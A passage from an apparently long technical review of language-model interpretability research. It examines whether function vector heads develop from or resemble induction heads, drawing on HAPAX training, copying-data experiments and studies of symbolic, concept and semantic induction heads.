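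Attempts to suppress induction heads directly had failed. When the researchers penalised the induction attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. When they reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many induction heads as in normal training. Yin and Steinhardt had proposed removing induction heads during training, but these failures suggest that this is hard while copying still helps the model predict the text.

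*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) supports the approach of changing the reward. In very small models, giving less weight to tokens that complete a repeated pattern almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving these tokens more weight made the heads form earlier and become stronger.

### How much induction survived

In the normal 1-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 128 heads had induction scores above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The ten highest-scoring heads averaged 61% in the normal model and 40% in the HAPAX model, so HAPAX greatly reduced the induction pattern without eliminating it.

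But many of the remaining heads don't copy. Şahin and colleagues mean-ablated the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads one at a time, at the last token of a repeated random sequence. Six of them had been lowering the probability of the right continuation. These heads find the token that came next the last time and lower its probability, which is useful in a model for which that token is never the right answer.

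The researchers offer another reason why the attention pattern survived. They took the normal model at step 5,000, recorded the output of the first layer that contains previous-token heads, and inserted it into an untrained copy of the same model. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. All the heads that scored above 0.10 were among the five strongest induction heads at the end of normal training. So some heads have a bias towards the induction pattern before training, which appears when they receive information about the previous token. The effect is small, though, and 0.122 is far below the score of a working induction head.

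### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Each cell of the table gives the normal model's accuracy first and the HAPAX model's second, both in percent. In the columns marked "answer kept out", no example in the prompt has the right answer to the query.

| Tasks | 1B, ordinary prompts | 1B, answer kept out | 2.8B, ordinary prompts | 2.8B, answer kept out |
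|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 spelling and letter rules | 28.6 / 27.3 | 25.7 / 31.7 | 25.1 / 30.0 | 23.2 / 34.8 |
| 4 word relations and forms, such as antonyms and plurals | 30.3 / 39.8 | 30.3 / 39.9 | 36.1 / 41.8 | 36.1 / 41.9 |
| 11 knowledge tasks, such as capitals | 18.1 / 18.8 | 12.4 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 24.9 | 16.5 / 28.3 |
| 8 translation tasks | 4.3 / 6.1 | 4.3 / 6.1 | 9.6 / 13.3 | 9.6 / 13.3 |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | 39.2 / 9.4 | 4.7 / 18.1 | 41.2 / 23.2 | 12.7 / 55.6 |
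| All 34 | 20.6 / 19.5 | 15.1 / 22.1 | 23.0 / 25.2 | 18.4 / 30.3 |

The two 1-billion-parameter models score similarly on ordinary prompts. The HAPAX model's small deficit comes entirely from the three sentence-level tasks (news topics, review sentiment and multiple-choice questions). Without them, the HAPAX model averages 20.4% and the normal model 18.8%.

Those three tasks have few possible labels, so the right one has usually appeared in the examples already. On sentiment, the HAPAX model scored 17.4% and the normal model 64.6%. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so an inability to tell positive reviews from negative ones can't alone explain the HAPAX model's score. The model probably avoided repeating labels, as it was trained to do.

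Both models were more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so their scores reflect some learning from the prompt as well as facts stored in the weights. But the scores are low. On antonyms, for example, the normal model got 0.7% right and the HAPAX model 2.2%, so we can infer little about either model from that task.

As expected, HAPAX harmed performance on extractive tasks. The normal 1-billion-parameter model was significantly better than its HAPAX counterpart on 23 of 28 tasks, and the larger normal model was significantly better on all 28. In the smaller model, accuracy at choosing the first of three items fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. Accuracy at picking colours or animals out of a list suffered much less, and the HAPAX model was slightly ahead on one version with five items (49.2% against 48.4%). So models can learn to select some words from the prompt even when training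 discourages repetition.

### Keeping the answer out of the examples

A model can get some answers right by copying from the examples, so it also needs testing on prompts whose examples leave the right answer out. When asked to name a musician's instrument, a task with only four labels, the normal model scored 23.9% on ordinary prompts but 0.0% when none of the five examples had the right instrument. It had apparently been repeating instruments from the examples without learning which instrument each musician plays.

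Across all 34 tasks, keeping the answer out lowered the normal model's accuracy from 20.6% to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. The two models' accuracy differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model was better on 26 of them. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model was better on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant.

These gains overstate how much better the HAPAX models learned the tasks. When the correct answer is kept out of the examples, every label shown is wrong for the new input, so a model trained not to repeat has an advantage. The sentiment task has only two labels, so all five examples have the same one, and a model that always gave the other would score 100% without reading the review. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7% on this version of the task and 28.8% on the ordinary one.

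The multiple-choice questions, which have five lettered options, have the same problem. If the right letter is missing from the examples and the other four are equally common, a model that picks at random among the missing letters will be right about 59% of the time. The larger HAPAX model scored 44.3%.

Tasks in which nearly every query has a different answer give a fairer comparison, because neither repeating labels nor avoiding them helps much. The HAPAX model with 1 billion parameters does well on these too, scoring 42.3% on capitals, compared with 29.6% for the normal model, and 78.2% on past tenses, compared with 55.3%. It was also ahead on most of the translation tasks. Some of this lead might come from making fewer copying mistakes, such as repeating the query word. Even so, strong copying seems unlikely to be a necessary stage for these tasks.

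The timing of learning supports the same conclusion. Şahin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter pair again from two other random seeds, for 18,000 steps. In the normal models, the token-loss difference, which is the improvement in loss from the 50th to the 500th token, peaked at step 1,600. But when the answer was kept out of the prompt, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model, then rose in both at about the same time. The sudden appearance of induction heads therefore didn't immediately improve accuracy on this test, and the models without it showed no obvious delay.

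Repeating labels from the examples may account for part of the early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt saw when induction heads appeared.

### Loss where copying can't help

Measured over all tokens, HAPAX removed the jump in the token-loss difference. In the two extra seeds, the difference levelled off at 0.42 nats for the normal models. For the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then went negative, meaning they predicted late tokens worse than early ones. This happened because they had learned to assign low probability to repetition, which is common late in a text.

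Şahin and colleagues then measured the loss only on tokens that copying could not have predicted. On these tokens, the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the normal one at both positions and gained more from the longer context. The gain built up gradually during training. The researchers conclude that the model had become better at using context in ways other than exact copying.

However, the choice of tokens probably favours the HAPAX model. It keeps "ran" in the example sentence and drops the second "cat", so it includes positions where copying would give the wrong token and leaves out those where copying would give the right one. This selection also matches the HAPAX model's training. Longer texts contain more earlier continuations, so ruling them out becomes more useful, and this alone would increase the token-loss difference on the selected tokens. The result shows that a model can gain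 from a long context without copying, but it doesn't show how much of that gain involves anything like learning a task.

### FV heads without strong induction heads

In an appendix, Şahin and colleagues used Todd and colleagues' method to look for function vector (FV) heads and found them in the HAPAX model as well. Removing FV heads hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high induction scores did. Their text doesn't quantify how strong the FV heads are in the two models, so HAPAX could have weakened them without preventing them from forming.

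This is the most direct evidence so far on the conjecture that induction heads are an early form of FV heads. If FV heads could arise only from strong copying heads, a model with hardly any strong copying heads should have had trouble developing FV heads. Early copying is therefore at most a common route to FV heads. The results also give little support to the weaker idea that copying helps models learn abstractive tasks faster, because accuracy rose at about the same time with and without it.

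The conjecture that FV heads develop from induction heads could still be true in other forms. Nobody tracked individual heads while the HAPAX model trained, so its FV heads may have had moderate induction scores earlier in training, as many did in Pythia. HAPAX also discourages only the last step of induction, which is copying. Heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and the token that followed it are still useful, even if they then have to lower the probability of that following token. Perhaps FV heads develop from heads that do this matching without copying.

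Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter mask, which treats tokens as repeats even if their embeddings are only similar (cosine similarity above 0.3). Copying fell to almost nothing, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks was only 10.9%. Accuracy on capitals held up at 29.1%, and accuracy on translation was higher than in the normal model, at 7.9%. The lower average could mean that loose matching helps with the other tasks, but it could equally come from losing more training signal, since the mask is designed to remove many tokens that aren't real repeats.

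Training may also have stopped too soon to show whether early induction affects how strong FV heads eventually become. FV scores in Pythia began to rise only around step 16,000, and the HAPAX runs ended between steps 18,000 and 25,000. The comparison also covers only three pairs of 1-billion-parameter models and one larger pair. The two extra seeds did repeat the main contrast, with eight and nine heads passing an induction score of 80% in the normal models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

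The results for previous-token heads fit the other possibility raised above, that induction heads and FV heads rely on the same heads in earlier layers. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's few-shot accuracy close to zero, while accuracy in the HAPAX models fell more gradually as more of these heads were removed. But the ablation doesn't show whether the damage passes through FV heads.

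### Training with extra copying

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead gave models extra practice at copying. They compared four kinds of training text in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One was natural text from the Pile. The other three added sequences of 20 random tokens to this text, each followed by the same tokens in the same order (forward copying), in reverse (backward copying), or in either order at random (mixed). At first, half of the natural passages had such a sequence inserted before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of the same size used the same amount of training compute, so the inserted sequences replaced some natural text.

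They tested few-shot learning with ten examples on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Ten of these are extractive, such as choosing the first item of a list, and nine are abstractive, such as capitalising a word. For the ablations, they zeroed the output of the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer because the layers have so few heads. The changes in the table are relative to each intact model's accuracy.

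| Model | Training text | Intact accuracy (%) | Change without induction heads (%) | Change without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Natural only | 9.6 | −14.6 | −4.2 |
| 0.5B | With forward copying | 7.8 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 0.5B | With backward copying | 8.4 | −8.3 | −1.2 |
| 0.5B | With mixed copying | 10.4 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| 1B | Natural only | 20.0 | −19.5 | −4.0 |
| 1B | With forward copying | 15.2 | −14.5 | −2.6 |
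| 1B | With backward copying | 14.7 | −12.9 | +0.7 |
| 1B | With mixed copying | 14.9 | −8.7 | −4.0 |

Extra copying didn't consistently improve few-shot learning, and at 1 billion parameters it was associated with lower accuracy, even on tasks that require copying. The model trained on natural text correctly chose the first of three items 69.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained with forward copying. On 14 standard benchmarks, the four kinds of training text made almost no difference.

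Sabry and Belz conclude that a data change can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. They write that the copying sequences "reliably" increased induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had higher induction scores than the forward-copying model, and 12 heads with positive scores compared with six. So at the size where accuracy differed most, the experiment didn't test the effect of increasing induction activity.

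Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the displaced text could explain the lower accuracy. All the models with copying sequences were worse at predicting held-out natural text. At 1 billion parameters, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 14.9, compared with 14.1 for the natural-text model.

In all 12 combinations of model size and training text, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. The relative drop was largest in the natural-text models. Sabry and Belz take this as a sign that these models concentrate induction in a few essential heads, while extra training on copying creates redundant ones. But of the 30 heads removed from each 1-billion-parameter model, more were actual induction heads in the natural-text model than in the forward-copying one, which may be enough to explain the larger drop. The absolute effects are also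 small, with accuracy in the natural-text model falling from 20.0% to about 16.1%.

They didn't compute FV scores, so the overlap with FV heads could explain part of these drops, as it could in Crosbie and Shutova's study.

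## Are function vector heads a more abstract kind of induction head?

On at least one kind of task, function vector (FV) heads do something that closely resembles induction, but they work with roles such as "first item in the line" instead of particular words. Whether they count as induction heads depends on how broadly one defines the term.

The induction score can't settle the question, because it tests only literal repetition. The random tokens in Olsson and colleagues' 2022 test have no meanings or roles, so a head that matches on either may score close to zero. Olsson and colleagues also admitted that earlier work had been "a bit vague" about the definition of an induction head. The researchers had found several behaviours that tended to occur together and used the name for any head that showed them.

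### A rule that literal copying can't follow

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more abstract kind of induction. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied task recognition.) They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts like this one, made of randomly chosen words:

> moon ^ table ^ moon  
> glass ^ tiger ^ glass  
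> paper ^ river ^

The rule is ABA, where the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "paper". Other prompts followed ABB, where the third item repeats the second. With two examples, the model got 95% of the answers right.

A head that follows the literal induction rule can't find "paper". At the last caret, it would attend to the tokens that followed earlier carets, which are "table", "moon", "tiger", "glass" and "river". "Paper" follows a line break. Yang and colleagues propose that the model gets the answer in three steps:

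1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act on the last item of each example. At the second "moon", such a head finds the first "moon" and passes on its place in the line instead of the word itself. The residual stream there now records that this item plays the role A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the final caret. They attend to the last item of each example, find the role A both times, and write the prediction that A comes next.
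3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the final caret. They use this prediction to find the item that plays the role A in the unfinished line, and copy "paper".

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues paired prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The prompt above would be paired with "table ^ moon ^ moon", "tiger ^ glass ^ glass", "river ^ paper ^", which follows ABB and also has the answer "paper". They then ran the first prompt, replacing one head's output with the same head's output from the second prompt. The answer should stay the same if the head carries the word "paper", but if it carries the role, the model should now repeat the second item of the first prompt and answer "river".

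The score for a head is the resulting shift in logits,

$$s = \big(z^*_{\text{river}} - z^*_{\text{paper}}\big) - \big(z_{\text{river}} - z_{\text{paper}}\big)$$

where $z$ is a logit in the ordinary run and $z^*$ the same logit after the replacement. If "river" is 3 below "paper" at first and 1 below afterwards, the head scores 2. Replacing outputs at the last item of each example identifies symbol abstraction heads, and replacing them at the final caret identifies symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads, both prompts follow the same rule but the words in the unfinished line swap places, so only a head that carries the word should have an effect.

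The effects appeared at the expected positions and in the expected layer order, and the heads mostly attended where the account predicts. When the researchers ablated any of the three kinds of head, starting with the highest-scoring ones, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only after nearly all the heads were gone.

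The outputs of the first two kinds of head kept some information about the words, so they weren't purely abstract. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB using their outputs was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely new words.

### The correlation with function vectors

Yang and colleagues then found that, across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated strongly with the FV score (0.86) but only weakly with the ordinary induction score (0.11). They concluded that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are "essentially the same set of attention heads", and that a function vector can result from induction over abstract roles.

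A later study cites the correlation with FV scores as 0.82. That matches the first version of the paper, from February 2025, which also gave 0.13 for ordinary induction. The revised version, from June 2025, gives 0.86 and 0.11.

The correlation of 0.86 is probably higher than it would be with FV scores from a broad set of tasks. In the paper's first version, Yang and colleagues describe computing the FV scores on ABA and ABB prompts, the same task they used for the symbolic induction scores. Both scores also come from replacing a head's output at the last token and measuring how much the answer changes. Measurements this similar should agree to some extent whatever the heads do. The low correlation with ordinary induction scores also doesn't show that the two sets of heads are "disjoint", as the paper puts it. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, and a few could be near the top of both lists without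 changing the correlation much.

Another result suggests that FV heads perform only part of the computation. Yang and colleagues computed FV scores at the last item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt. These scores correlated with those of symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but hardly at all with those of symbolic induction heads (0.06). They interpret this to mean that symbol abstraction heads work out the task in each example and symbolic induction heads combine the results. If so, the standard FV score would miss the symbol abstraction heads, because it is computed at the last token of the prompt.

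They also tested 12 other models. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had all three kinds of head, but the four GPT-2 models showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads and did poorly on the task. Yin and Steinhardt had obtained working function vectors from the same GPT-2 models on other tasks. FV heads can therefore develop without symbol abstraction, the first of the three steps, and the three-step account may describe only some of what FV heads do.

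Yang and colleagues found the same three stages on letter puzzles and on word analogies with synonyms or antonyms. But the correlation between heads' scores on word analogies and on the other tasks was weak or even negative, as was the correlation between their scores on synonyms and antonyms. Different heads may therefore carry out the same steps on different tasks. By contrast, Todd and colleagues found that mostly the same heads had the highest FV scores across tasks.

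### Which heads write the task signal and which read it

A correlation can't show that a function vector does the same job as symbolic induction heads. If the vector does the same job, adding it to a prompt should make those heads unnecessary, while the retrieval heads should still be needed to turn the signal into an answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested these predictions in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 208 heads.

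For each rule, Wessel averaged the output of each of 29 heads at the final caret over prompts with ten examples, then summed the averages into one vector. The test prompts had no examples, only an unfinished line such as "paper ^ river ^". Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, added it to the residual stream at layer 12, and then repeated the test after zero-ablating either the seven symbolic induction heads or the nine retrieval heads. The table gives accuracy in percent.

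| Prompt without examples | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Function vector added | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Removing the retrieval heads eliminated most of the vector's benefit under both rules. Removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference on ABB and reduced the gain on ABA by about a quarter. This is good evidence that, on this task, symbolic induction heads write the signal and retrieval heads read it. An injected vector can replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but it can't do the retrieval heads' job of picking out "paper" from the line.

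The difference between the rules may come from ordinary induction. In "paper ^ river ^", "river" followed the earlier caret, so literal copying would give the right answer under ABB and the wrong one under ABA. This would fit the model's higher accuracy on ABB with no examples and with one (57%, compared with 17% on ABA), but Wessel didn't test this explanation.

The vector is an imprecise stand-in for the symbolic induction heads, because only seven of the 29 heads that went into it are symbolic induction heads, and the sum includes the retrieval heads' own average outputs. A vector built from the seven alone would be a cleaner test. The effect also depends heavily on the vector's strength. Without multiplication, the ABA vector raised accuracy only to 2%, and at 100 times its original strength, accuracy fell back to 21.5%. The results therefore show what the retrieval heads can respond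 to, but not how strong a signal they normally receive. Wessel also reports no control that ablated random heads after adding the vector, although the unchanged result on ABB makes general damage a less likely explanation.

In another experiment, without the multiplier, Wessel took the outputs of the symbolic induction and retrieval heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% on ABA and from about 8% to 73% on ABB. Inserting only the symbolic induction heads' outputs raised accuracy to 31% on ABA and 42% on ABB.

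To check whether these outputs depend on particular words, Wessel also took them from prompts that shared no words with the test prompt. On ABA, switching from the same words to different ones lowered accuracy from 31% to 23% in Gemma and raised it from 36% to 39% in Llama 3.1 8B. So the heads' output mostly represents the rule in Gemma and almost entirely does so in Llama, as expected of a function vector.

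Wessel describes the circuit as latent because its parts work before the prompt contains any examples. In one sense this has to be true, since the weights don't change between prompts. It is more informative that examples mostly strengthen the same heads. In Gemma, four of the five strongest symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five with one, two, four and ten examples, while individual effects grew by up to eight times. But in Qwen 3 4B, only one head stayed in the top five throughout.

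The reading step must work differently on a task such as naming capitals. A retrieval head can copy "paper" because the word is in the prompt, but "Cairo" isn't, so some other later component has to read the signal and look up the answer.

### Concept induction heads

Another way to make induction more abstract is to copy a word's meaning instead of its tokens. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane", and an ordinary induction head copies them one by one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that attend to the last token, "ane", where the model has gathered information about the whole word.

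To find them, they placed a multi-token name after some random tokens, then repeated the random tokens. They recorded a head's output at the point where the name would come next and inserted it into a prompt where the name hadn't appeared. They scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the name's second token, one position later. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of the first token but not the second. To score ordinary induction heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the increase in the probability of the first one.

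Scores for concept induction heads and ordinary induction heads didn't correlate in any of the four models, which had roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the ablation tests, each prompt contained a list of ten words followed by a second list with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and the model had to supply the last entry. In Llama 2 7B, mean-ablating concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copies. Ablating ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense tokens but left translation intact. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

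Pythia 6.9B didn't fit this pattern. Removing its ordinary induction heads also damaged translations, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the two kinds of head are partly fused in this model, which was trained on much less text than the others. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, they didn't exclude the top FV heads from removal, so some of the damage could come from heads that are both induction heads and FV heads.

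They separated concept induction heads from FV heads with translation prompts. Each had five examples and a word to translate, and they moved the outputs of many heads at once from one prompt to another:

- When they moved concept induction heads' outputs from a Spanish-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-Chinese prompt, Llama 2 7B gave the Chinese word for "child". The word changed and the language stayed the same.
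- When they moved FV heads' outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model translated the original word into English instead of Russian. The language changed and the word stayed the same.

A model needs both the word and the language to translate, which explains why removing FV heads also lowered translation accuracy.

The two groups seem to do different jobs, but the separation isn't complete. FV heads failed to switch the output to Italian when Feucht and colleagues used the Spanish-Italian and Japanese-Chinese prompts. Concept induction heads worked least well on the French-English and German-Russian prompts, where FV heads worked best. The two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. In both Llama models, the same head ranks first on both scores by a large margin, so at least one head may do both jobs.

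### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related one. If a text has described a pen as a tool for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely. The relations came from grammar, such as a verb and its object, or from annotations of how the things mentioned in a scientific abstract are related.

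For each word the head attends to strongly, Ren and colleagues computed the probability $p_k$ that the head's output alone would give to each earlier token $k$. They kept only increases above the average $\bar p$ and measured the share that went to the related word:

$$\text{relation index} = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0,\, p_k - \bar p)$$

If three tokens exceed the average by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, and the related word is the first, the index is 0.3. The strongest heads in InternLM2-1.8B came close to 0.3 for subjects and objects of verbs. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the index stayed below 0.1.

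This index measures a different kind of abstraction from the one measured in the other two studies. A semantic induction head attends to one word and passes on a different one instead of copying it. Ren and colleagues didn't require the current token to match anything earlier in the text, so a head can qualify without doing the matching half of induction.

Ren and colleagues also trained a model of about a billion parameters and saved frequent checkpoints. Some heads' relation indexes began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps (roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens), when the model also began to choose the right labels in few-shot classification. They infer that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. But the timing is only weak evidence, because they didn't ablate the heads and other heads' relation indexes had been rising from the start. Some heads' copying scores began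 to fall at around step 1,000, which resembles Yin and Steinhardt's later finding that future FV heads lose their high induction scores. But Ren and colleagues didn't compute FV scores, so their study can't show whether semantic induction heads and FV heads are the same.

### How widely should "induction" apply?

The table compares what each kind of head does and how it relates to FV heads.

| Kind of head | Attends to | Passes on | Evidence on FV heads |
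|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | The token after an earlier copy of the current one | That token | Mostly different heads |
| Concept induction | The end of the word that is due next | The word's meaning | Weak correlation, different effects on translation |
| Semantic induction | A word in the text | A related word | No comparison |
| Symbolic induction | The last item of each example | The role of the next item | Strong correlation on ABA and ABB |

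The case for a wide definition is that most of these heads use the same general method of finding a relevant earlier place and using what stood there to predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads in large models might match similar items as well as identical ones. Yang and colleagues go further and use "induction" for any prediction of the next item based on which items followed which in the context. A wide definition would also fit Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many FV heads start out with high induction scores, since these heads could have kept this method while changing what they apply it to.

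The way symbolic induction heads find their targets gives reason to doubt that they are an abstract version of ordinary induction heads. An ordinary induction head matches the current token with the token before its target, so an abstract version should match the role before its target. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The item before the last is B in the first rule and C in the second, so the keys should differ between the rules if they represent the preceding role, but not if they represent position. The keys and queries mostly represented position within the example. The heads may therefore attend to the last item of each example because it comes last. Yang and colleagues reply that position can support predictions that depend on several earlier items, which matching only the preceding role can't.

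FV heads also differ in the information they output. The output of an ordinary or concept induction head depends on which word should come next, while the average output of an FV head represents the task, regardless of the query. By this test, concept induction heads are abstract induction heads but FV heads are not, even if both attend to similar places. Yin and Steinhardt take a middle position, conjecturing that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism.

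Whether the ablation results are evidence against the 2022 hypothesis depends on how broadly induction heads are defined. Yin and Steinhardt chose the induction heads they removed by their scores on repeated random tokens, so they may have left concept and symbolic induction heads in place. If the term covers only heads that copy literally, their results are evidence against induction as the main source of few-shot accuracy in larger models. If it also covers the more abstract heads, the results suggest that abstract induction matters more than literal copying, which is compatible with the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

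The models that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying could still have learned to match roles or meanings, so these results also leave open whether few-shot learning needs a more abstract form of induction.

A wide definition is also harder to test. If a head counts as an induction head whenever it attends to the labels in earlier examples and passes on something about them, FV heads qualify almost automatically, and no ablation of them could count against the hypothesis. Testing it requires specifying what the heads match. For example, a researcher could vary the number of items in each line, so that the informative item no longer has a fixed position but still follows the same role. Heads that match roles should still find it, while heads that rely on position should start to miss it.
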